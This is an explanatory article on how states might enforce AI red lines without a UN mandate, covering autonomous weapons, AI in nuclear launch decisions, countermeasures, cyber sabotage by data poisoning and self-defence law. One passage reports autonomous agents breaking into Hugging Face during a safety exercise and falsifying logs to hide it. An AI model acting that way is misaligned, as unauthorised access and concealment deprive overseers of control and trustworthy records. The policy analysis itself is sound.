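# Enforcing AI red lines without a multilateral mandate

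## What are AI red lines, and what is enforcement without a mandate?

An AI red line is a publicly declared limit on what people may use artificial intelligence for, what an AI system may do, or what developers may build. Most are not legally binding. Governments, scientists, companies and campaigners have set red lines against weapons that pick their own targets, the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and, more recently, AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control. The idea comes from arms control, where states agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons.

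Declaring a limit does not enforce it. States have no government above them, so a state that breaks a rule answers to other states, if to anyone. A mandate is authorisation to act against a violator, either from the Security Council under the UN Charter or from a body that a treaty gives powers over its members. Enforcement without a mandate is anything a state or coalition does to stop or punish a violation without such authorisation, from a public rebuke to an air strike. The lack of a mandate does not by itself make a measure unlawful, since states may do a good deal on their own authority, and other governments may or may not see the measure as legitimate.

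### Limits on use, on behaviour and on development

The widest attempt to gather support for such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society petition run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers endorse no particular list of red lines, but they separate limits on use, which govern what people do with a system, from limits on behaviour, which govern what the system itself can do. Some proposals go further and would stop developers from building certain systems.

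These differences affect enforcement. If a government chooses to hand a launch decision to a machine, others can condemn that choice. If a system copies itself onto outside servers against its developer's wishes, it is less clear who crossed the line. A limit on development applies before any harm has occurred, so whoever enforces it must rely on a forecast of harm.

Of the limits on use, the one on autonomous weapons has the longest diplomatic history. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its operator may not know what it will strike, or when and where, as A News explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose remote pilot chooses the target does not qualify. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the UN debate goes back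 to 2013, when a special rapporteur to the Human Rights Council raised the danger to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the others. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly.

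General Assembly resolutions of this kind are non-binding recommendations, and no treaty yet forbids autonomous weapons as a class. But international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires every party to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. So a state does not break the law merely by fielding an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. It may well break the law through the attacks the weapon carries out.

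The promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions is set out in much less text. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, provided for no inspections, and did not commit any other nuclear-armed state.

Xi and Donald Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, if the American account is right. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same sentence he spoke of "major military actions", which is a much narrower commitment. None of the written statements released after the talks mentions the agreement,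 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Many more states have backed a red line on mass surveillance and social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct). In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that calls for a prohibition on AI for both purposes, but it is not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act legally bans a category of "unacceptable risk" applications, but only within the Union. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets binding rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law for the states that join it, but the rules are general and do not single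 out technologies. Private contracts can also include red lines. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the AI company Anthropic's refusal, in early 2026, to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

Limits on AI behaviour come mostly from scientists and companies. In a 2024 statement from Beijing by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, leading experts called for red lines against systems that replicate or improve themselves without human approval. At a summit in Seoul the same year, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a model's severe risks as intolerable unless they could adequately reduce them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting development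 of a model with critical cyber-offensive ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Companies can rewrite these public promises on their own.

The worry behind AI red lines already has a real example. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

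One limit on AI behaviour does overlap with binding international law. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions forbid the weapons themselves, so a state that built one with AI's help would breach existing treaties. Both conventions also forbid helping others acquire such weapons, but it is much less clear whether releasing a model that could give such help counts as forbidden assistance.

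Limits on development have the weakest legal basis. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts endorsed in 2018, contain a "termination principle" that requires shutting down any system over which humans can no longer keep meaningful control. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* derive from this principle a ban on developing systems that nobody could immediately terminate. The most sweeping proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. This is one legislator's appeal, and President Trump opposes any "globalist" regulation of the technology, according to VOA. His administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its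 name for AI in general, so American statements about SI usually concern existing systems as well as hypothetical ones.

### The state of negotiations in December 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but had not decided whether it should be legally binding. The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to take the next step. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

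The conference ended in Geneva before dawn on 21 November without that step. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will draft an instrument and recommend its legal nature, and a binding protocol remains one option, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Diplomats also call the experts' instructions a "mandate", but that mandate lets the experts draft a text and gives nobody the power to enforce it.

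The result owes much to the convention's consensus rule, which lets any one of its 128 parties block a proposal. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week.

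Talks between Washington and Beijing focus on warning and hardly touch on prohibition. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

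Many of the necessary rules and agreements are not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for notifying each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

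The UN's own initiative is even less binding. On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, closed a summit in Bridgetown by calling on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, which would include independent tests of advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, and the agenda left out military AI. The closing declaration is a political appeal, and there is no evidence yet of commitments from Washington or Beijing, as the Berliner Zeitung noted in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

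Smaller coalitions have gone ahead without the two leading powers. Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission behind a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. His argument that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, is an early theory of enforcement without a mandate.

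None of these results meets the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which required an operational agreement with enforcement. The organisers also described more modest goals for the end of 2026: a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a ministerial statement by willing states that launches negotiations. The First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons comes close to the first goal, though for only one red line. It won 163 votes in New York, but the same request failed a month later in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

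### Who could grant a mandate

Only the UN Security Council can give a mandate that overrides the objections of the state concerned. Under the UN Charter, the Council first determines that a situation threatens or breaches the peace (Article 39). It may then order economic sanctions and other measures short of force, and these bind every UN member (Articles 41 and 25). If it considers such measures inadequate, it may authorise military action (Article 42).

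Each of these decisions needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can defeat it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement. A permanent member may vote on enforcement in its own case, so it can veto sanctions against itself as well as against an ally. Sponsors who expect a veto tend to drop the draft.

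The United States and China dominate AI development, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. All three can veto Security Council mandates, so a mandate against any of them is out of reach, and one against a state that any of them protects would be very hard to get. The General Assembly has no veto, and since 1950 it has claimed the power to recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, but it cannot order them.

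A treaty body offers another route in principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in states that have accepted its safeguards. When it finds a serious breach, however, its main recourse is to report the state to the Security Council, where the veto again applies. AI has no such agency. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes one to verify compliance and leaves punishment to national governments within their own jurisdictions. That would work against a company, but it leaves open who acts when the violator is a government.

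The Council has discussed AI several times without claiming a role as enforcer. At its first meeting on the subject, in 2023, China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", as Arab News recalls in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Council held further high-level meetings in 2024 and 2025. The statement of 31 December 2025 on AI and international security came from four of the fifteen members (Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia) rather than the Council as a body. The four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to keep following the subject, but took no position on how AI should be governed. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

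Those divisions resurfaced on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing good practice, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China can more easily voice support for a central UN role while it can rely on the United States to refuse. It also risks little by doing so, since it would keep its veto over any measure against itself.

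### The ladder of measures

Without a mandate, a government can respond to a violation only with measures it can take alone or with partners. These measures can be roughly ranked by how far they intrude on the target state.

| Measure | What it could mean against an AI violation | Legal footing, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Naming the violator, publishing evidence, sponsoring a resolution that condemns it | Open to any state |
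| Diplomatic steps | Expelling envoys, breaking off an AI dialogue | Retorsion: unfriendly but lawful |
| Sanctions | Freezing the assets of a laboratory or arms maker, refusing visas to its staff | Retorsion, or a countermeasure if the step would normally breach a duty to the target |
| Export controls and market exclusion | Withholding chips or cloud computing, shutting a firm's products out | Depends on trade treaties |
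| Cyber operations | Corrupting the training of a model, disabling a weapon's command link | Disputed |
| Force | Destroying a data centre, a weapons factory or a launch system | Forbidden, outside self-defence and Council authorisation |

The measures are ordered by how intrusive they are, not by how much suffering they cause. A broad trade embargo can hurt far more people than the sabotage of one server hall. Some measures fall between the rungs, such as boarding a ship at sea to seize a cargo of chips. States also combine measures. Pytlak mentions that cyber operations reportedly supported the US military operation in Venezuela in January 2026.

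The United States already uses the fourth rung on AI, though not to enforce a red line. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. There is no declared limit that Beijing could respect to have the controls lifted. Enforcement needs such a limit, because the target must be able to end the pressure by changing its conduct.

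### Three invented cases

State A is at war with a neighbour. It uses drones that search an area after launch and attack people who match a sensor profile, with no operator approving the strike. State A belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where it helped block a binding rule, and a permanent member of the Security Council supplies its arms. State A does not deny using the drones, but argues that they comply with humanitarian law and that it never accepted the red line its critics invoke.

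State B has nuclear weapons and fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. It therefore connects an AI system to its command network and lets the system order a launch if it concludes that an attack is under way. State B had publicly declared that humans would always make this decision, but it signed no treaty requiring this. So far, nothing is visible from outside, and nobody has died. If the system orders a launch by mistake, other states may have only minutes to react.

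In a hypothetical case, State C and a dozen other states have signed a binding agreement not to train AI systems above a set level of capability until independent testers have confirmed that humans can control them. Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a model. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. A government-backed laboratory exceeds the limit in a data centre on State C's territory, using imported chips. State C says its rivals were about to do the same. The agreement provides for consultations but has no clause on what happens if they fail.

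## What does international law allow a state to do without a mandate?

International law leaves a state free to do whatever no rule forbids. A state is bound by the treaties it has joined and by customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Most AI red lines are in neither. A government that wants to enforce one therefore has to start with its own obligations. It needs no legal justification for a response that breaks no duty to the target state, but if the response does break one, the government will usually have to show that the target broke the law first.

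### Unfriendly but lawful measures

The lower rungs of the ladder are mostly retorsion. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafts statements of international law, defined retorsion as unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation of the state engaging in it. The Commission's examples include limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. States often use retorsion in response to a breach of law, but they can also use it when there has been no breach. It does not have to be proportionate, and the state does not have to warn its target.

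In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had cut off aid to Nicaragua and then, in 1985, all trade. The Court found that this economic pressure did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because no state has to keep trading with another unless it has promised to. But the embargo was still unlawful, because a 1956 friendship treaty committed the United States to trade with Nicaragua.

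The same test would apply to a ban on selling chips to State A, B or C. No general rule requires anyone to sell chips, and a government could refuse because of a red line that State B never agreed to, or for no stated reason. Trade treaties narrow this freedom, though they commonly contain exceptions for national security. In practice, a government that has no trade or research ties with State B has little to cut off.

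### Countermeasures need a broken rule

Other measures do breach a legal duty. Treaties guarantee airlines' landing rights abroad, and many lawyers hold that a foreign central bank's reserves are immune from confiscation. A state that cancels the flights or takes the reserves acts unlawfully unless it can justify the step, usually as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) list countermeasures, alongside consent and self-defence, among the circumstances that excuse an otherwise unlawful act.

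The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). International courts still often rely on them, and several of the conditions they set for countermeasures come from earlier judgments. The table applies them to State C, whose government-backed laboratory trained a model above the agreed limit.

| Article | Condition | What it means against State C |
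|---|---|---|
| 49 | Respond to a breach that has already happened; act only against the responsible state and only to make it comply; keep the measure temporary and, as far as possible, reversible | Other parties may suspend a research treaty with State C, but may not wipe the laboratory's data as a punishment |
| 50 | Use no force; respect basic human rights, peremptory norms (rules that no state may set aside, even by treaty), embassies and agreed procedures for settling disputes | Nobody may bomb the data centre or detain State C's diplomats |
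| 51 | Keep the measure commensurate with the injury, considering the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake | Hard to judge before the model has harmed anyone |
| 52 | Demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, unless urgent steps are necessary; stop if the breach has ended and a court is hearing the dispute | Parties may freeze funds at once if a warning would let State C move them |
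| 53 | End the measure once the state has complied | State C must stop the training and make good the breach, perhaps by deleting the model |

Most red lines cannot be enforced through countermeasures, because a countermeasure must respond to a prior breach of international law, and breaking a political pledge is not such a breach. When the United States complained of Nicaragua's military build-up, the International Court of Justice answered that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except rules that the state itself has accepted. The same holds for autonomous weapons and very capable AI models.

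State B may have a legal duty even without a treaty, because a public promise can bind a state. In 1974 the Court held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, since France had intended to commit itself. But the Court does not infer such an intention lightly. When Nicaragua's revolutionary government promised the Organization of American States that it would hold free elections, the Court treated the promise as political rather than legally binding. So State B's duty would depend largely on how it worded its pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Diplomats who want to avoid a legal duty choose words that don't create one. Biden and Xi, for example, affirmed the need for human control but did not promise to maintain it.

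Humanitarian law does bind State A, so its neighbour suffers a legal wrong if the drones strike civilians indiscriminately. But the neighbour could demand only that State A stop such attacks and repair the damage, not that it give up autonomous weapons. These demands would help enforce the red line only if State A found that its drones could not comply with humanitarian law.

Existing law may also cover some of what AI systems do without orders. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for mines that damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. It held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked networks abroad, and their home government knew and did nothing, the victims could invoke this duty without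 any AI red line. *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, an article in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery about a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for NATO's cyber defence centre, reports that most NATO members regard the duty as binding in cyberspace, while Britain and the United States do not think it is binding there yet.

Only State C has legally breached the red line itself. Under Article 42, a breach can injure every party to an agreement when each party's restraint depends on everyone else's. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, and a cap on AI training works the same way, so any of the dozen other parties could respond in its own name. State C's excuse that its rivals were about to exceed the limit fails, because a suspected future breach does not justify a present one. The agreement's consultation clause does not protect State C for long.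 The other parties have to use it, but consultations cannot produce a binding decision, and only proceedings before a body that can issue one would oblige them to suspend countermeasures.

They would still be acting at their own risk. According to the International Law Commission, a state that misjudges whether the other side broke the law is itself responsible for the unlawful measure it took. If independent testers later found that State C's model was below the agreed limit, the states that had cancelled its flights would be in breach, even if they had acted in good faith.

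A state enforcing a limit on AI development may also struggle to show that its response is proportionate. In the leading case, from 1978, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US West Coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this response, although it caused greater losses than the original wrong, because they also weighed the principle at stake for international aviation. In a 1997 case, Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the Danube. The International Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its share of the river. Both tribunals were comparing injuries that had already occurred. A state enforcing an AI limit may have no such injury to point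 to, and would then have to rely on the gravity of the breach.

A countermeasure does not have to concern the same subject as the breach, but the Commission thought a closely related one was more likely to be judged proportionate. The most closely related response to State C would be to train above the limit too. The law of treaties similarly lets each of the other parties suspend the agreement for itself when one party's serious breach changes the position of them all. Suspension would be lawful, but either response would end the red line, so parties that want to keep the limit have to put pressure on State C in another area.

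### When the responding state is not the injured one

Most governments that object to State A's drones have not been hit by them. Under Article 48, any state may still demand that another stop breaking an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, such as the ban on aggression. A member of a group of states may do the same for a rule that protects the group's common interest. The articles leave open whether a state that has not been injured may also take countermeasures.

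The articles on state responsibility deliberately omit a right for any state to take countermeasures against serious breaches. James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who guided the articles to completion, had proposed such a right in 2000. After several governments objected, he accepted a British suggestion and replaced it with Article 54 (Dawidowicz 2015, *Third-party countermeasures*). The article preserves the right to take "lawful measures" and leaves open whether these include countermeasures.

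The objectors feared that countermeasures would be abused. Tanzania called them a threat to small and weak states, and members of the Commission spoke of vigilantism. Supporters replied that governments with a recognised peaceful means of enforcement would be less tempted to use force, as NATO had done without a mandate when it bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Both arguments apply to AI. The states that could withhold the most chips and cloud services are also the strongest, and a coalition that is not allowed to freeze State A's assets might consider harsher options.

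The International Court of Justice touched on the question in 1986. The United States argued that its support for rebels in Nicaragua helped El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, where Nicaragua was supplying rebels. The Court held that only those three states could have taken proportionate countermeasures. But the American measures involved force, which countermeasures may not, and the three states had not asked for them. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), therefore doubts that the judgment settles the matter for peaceful measures taken at a victim's request.

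State practice since then can be read in two ways. The Commission knew of a handful of cases. In 1998, for example, Britain wanted to ban Yugoslav flights over the repression in Kosovo, but its aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. Britain first planned to give the notice, then stopped the flights at once, arguing that President Slobodan Milosevic's human rights record had forfeited his government's right to it. The Commission judged such practice sparse and found no clearly recognised entitlement to take such measures. *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice* (Dawidowicz, 2017) argues that there were already far more relevant cases in 2001 than the Commission cited, and that they have multiplied since. In 2012, for example, some 60 states in a working group on sanctions endorsed freezing the assets of Syria's central bank and senior officials. The book also notes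 that Tanzania itself, despite its warnings, had taken measures of this kind against South Africa and Burundi.

A later article, *Third-Party Countermeasures*, accepts that sanctions have become common but denies that they prove a legal right. Customary law requires states to believe that the law allows what they do, and governments that impose sanctions usually defend them as foreign policy. Many sanctions break no legal duty, as *Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) observes, so governments may often be right not to mention countermeasures. The hardest recent test was the Russian central bank's reserves, which Western governments froze after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European governments debated confiscating them but settled in 2024 on using the profits instead. They may have doubted that the law allowed more, or feared for their banks. The sceptics have the stronger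 argument for now, because a state that does not give its legal grounds may be avoiding the question.

Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that states that had not been directly injured should be able to apply countermeasures in support of a victim (quoted in Schmitt and Watts 2021). Four months later France's defence ministry said that collective countermeasures were not authorised. Delerue thinks the two positions were closer than they looked, because Estonia was at first calling for the law to change. In 2021, though, Estonia listed collective countermeasures among the rights that states already have.

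By June 2025, 33 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace, and only 11 of them had addressed countermeasures by states that were not injured. Delerue counts six that clearly support them in some form, though on different grounds. Poland bases the right on the importance of the broken rule, such as the ban on aggression, and Estonia on the victim's need for help. Canada found too little state practice to conclude that collective countermeasures are lawful, and China's published position does not mention countermeasures.

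A coalition acting against State A thus has no secure right to breach the obligations it owes that state. A narrower option is for a third state to help the injured state take its own countermeasures, which Chatham House says is allowed within limits. State A's neighbour could ask an ally for technical assistance, though the neighbour would still have to make the decision itself.

### Sabotage through computer networks

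A cyber operation that corrupts a training run or cuts a drone's command link may do no visible damage, and its legality is harder to judge than that of an embargo or a bomb. The customary rule against intervention forbids states to coerce one another on matters that each may decide for itself, such as its economic system. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter separately bans force, and NATO members treat a cyber operation as force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack.

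Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, applied these rules to Chinese AI development in a summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They mainly considered data poisoning, which means slipping corrupted examples into a model's training data. In their view, China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an actual or imminent armed attack, so the United States could not sabotage it in self-defence. They also think the research is in most cases not a prohibited intervention, so there is no wrongful act to justify a countermeasure.

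Corn and Jensen still think some sabotage would be lawful, because an operation that breaks no rule needs no excuse. In their view, data poisoning would probably fall short of force, and it would count as intervention only if the saboteur meant to dictate China's conduct or deprive it of a protected right. No rule forbids sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage. They don't recommend sabotage, but they point out that states have long sabotaged one another in peacetime. Covert practice is weak evidence of what the law permits, though, because governments rarely admit to it and almost never claim a right to it. Many lawyers regard Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, yet no state has publicly called it one.

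Under the coercion test, enforcing a red line comes closer to prohibited intervention than mere rivalry does, because enforcement has to aim at changing the target's policy. A state that secretly slows a rival's research may not be trying to dictate anything, but one that ruins State C's training run and promises to do it again until State C respects the limit is trying to change State C's policy. The saboteur could claim a countermeasure against State C, because State C's treaty obligation means it may no longer decide alone whether to train AI above the limit. Article 52 would normally require the saboteur to give notice first, which would remove the element of surprise. The saboteur could not claim a countermeasure against State B if State B's pledge was only political.

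The argument for lawful sabotage also depends on the view that sovereignty is not itself a rule that a state can break. Britain holds this view, treating sovereignty as a principle behind other rules. The United States gives it some support, but most NATO members disagree, according to ComplexDiscovery, and hold that entering another state's networks can be unlawful even without force or coercion. ComplexDiscovery's account suggests that most would see a breach where an operation causes physical damage, injury or other substantial harm, and none where the effects are negligible. They would decide everything in between case by case.

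Poisoned training data would fall in that middle ground. It breaks no equipment, but it could waste months of work and a lot of money. Making one model slightly less reliable might not count as a violation, but ruining a whole national programme probably would. British lawyers could therefore approve an operation that most of Britain's allies would call a violation, and the target could respond with countermeasures of its own. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is best read as a description of what Washington or London could defend, not as settled law.

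The plea of necessity does not require a prior breach by the other side. It lets a state break a duty if nothing else would protect one of its essential interests from a grave and imminent peril, provided that doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other side. In the Danube case the Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent once its arrival is certain and inevitable. A government convinced that State C's model would escape human control might plead necessity, but it would have to defend a disputed forecast as a certainty and explain why talks or a chip embargo could not have worked. Necessity also cannot excuse the use of force in breach of the Charter.

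### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits UN members from threatening or using force against another state. It does not apply if the other state consents or the Security Council authorises the action. Otherwise, a state may use force only in self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must report to the Council, and its response must be necessary and proportionate.

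In the Nicaragua case the Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify. The United States has never accepted this limit and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. On either view, the right to use force in self-defence depends on who attacked whom, not on the type of weapon. The Court also held that other states may join in a victim's defence only if the victim asks them to. If State A invaded its neighbour, other states may fight beside the neighbour at its request, whether or not State A's drones have human operators. If the neighbour was the aggressor, State A's use of autonomous weapons gives no state a right to attack it.

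Governments disagree about how early a threatened state may act. The classic formula comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in British Canada. British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it in December 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain it would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers treat these words as the test for pre-emptive force, meaning force used when an attack is about to happen. Others rely on the wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter and accept no right of self-defence until an attack is under way. The International Court of Justice declined to decide the point in 1986.

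Preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later, has far less support. The United States argued in its 2002 security strategy that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General answered two years later that a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. In Resolution 487 of 1981, the Council had already condemned Israel's strike on an Iraqi reactor.

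A legal case for using force or sabotage against a superintelligence project needs something close to the American argument of 2002. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. The most persuasive legal version of this claim would treat a threat as imminent when the last chance to stop it is about to pass. If a finished superintelligence could disable every rival's defences, a state that waited for an attack would be too late to respond. But Article 51 requires an attack, and a last chance to prevent one does not meet that requirement. The attack would also have to be the work of a state or some other attacker, so if State C's laboratory lost control of its model by accident, the result would be a disaster but not an attack. The draft treaty in *An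 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, invokes Article 51, but its parties could not sign away the Charter rights of a state that did not join.

Under the *Caroline* test, State B could not lawfully bomb the command centre just because an AI system had been connected to the launch network. The connection raises the risk of a mistaken launch but is not an attack. Once the system orders a launch, the threat is instant and overwhelming, as the test requires, but by then the right to strike first is of little use.

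States that cannot claim self-defence sometimes claim a right of self-help. Britain did so in the Corfu Channel case. Three weeks after mines exploded in the channel, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters there without permission, and Britain argued that it had needed the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The Court upheld Britain's claim over the explosions but rejected the supposed right to intervene as "the manifestation of a policy of force", which international law could not admit however weak its institutions were. It treated Albania's own failures as extenuating, and the only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration that Britain had violated its sovereignty. A government that raided State C's data centre to seize the training records would be in roughly Britain's position in 1949. Even if it were right that State C had committed a breach, the raid itself might still be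 unlawful.

Britain also claims an exception for force used to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, but most governments do not accept it. An independent commission called NATO's war over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate".

### If the red line becomes binding law

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A protocol against autonomous weapons would therefore not bind State A, which could stay out as easily as it blocked the negotiations. But if State B signed an agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, it would be in breach from the day it connected the system, even if no accident followed. The other parties could then take countermeasures if they could prove what it had done.

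Customary law binds even states that have signed no treaty, but it forms slowly, and votes alone do not create it. In 1996 the Court considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that described the use of nuclear weapons as unlawful. It found that they did not establish a customary ban, because many states had voted against them or abstained and the nuclear powers still relied on deterrence. The 163 votes in October 2026 for talks on autonomous weapons are even weaker evidence of a customary rule, since a request for negotiations implies that the rule does not exist yet. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can escape it, and State A has been preparing that defence in Geneva.

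If a customary ban emerged and states owed it to the international community as a whole, every government could demand that State A comply. What else they could do would depend on how the uncertainty over Article 54 was resolved. Force would remain unlawful. Even when a state seriously violates a peremptory norm, the Commission's articles call on other states to cooperate "through lawful means" to end the violation.

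Parties to a treaty can also change the remedies for breaching it. They can give up countermeasures, as European Union members have done among themselves, or require permission for them. A World Trade Organization member, for example, needs authorisation before it suspends trade concessions in response to a breach of the organisation's rules. Parties can also agree to stronger measures. African Union members have accepted in advance that the Union may intervene on their territory in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The agreement that State C signed could have given an agency the power to order a data centre to close or to disable its chips remotely. Other states would then have had a mandate to act on the agency's decision.

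## How can punishing a violation strengthen or weaken a norm?

A state can weaken a red line even by enforcing it lawfully. A red line lasts only if governments keep expecting one another to respect it. These shared expectations are norms, and they can exist without any law behind them. The survival of a red line without legal force depends heavily on how governments react to violations.

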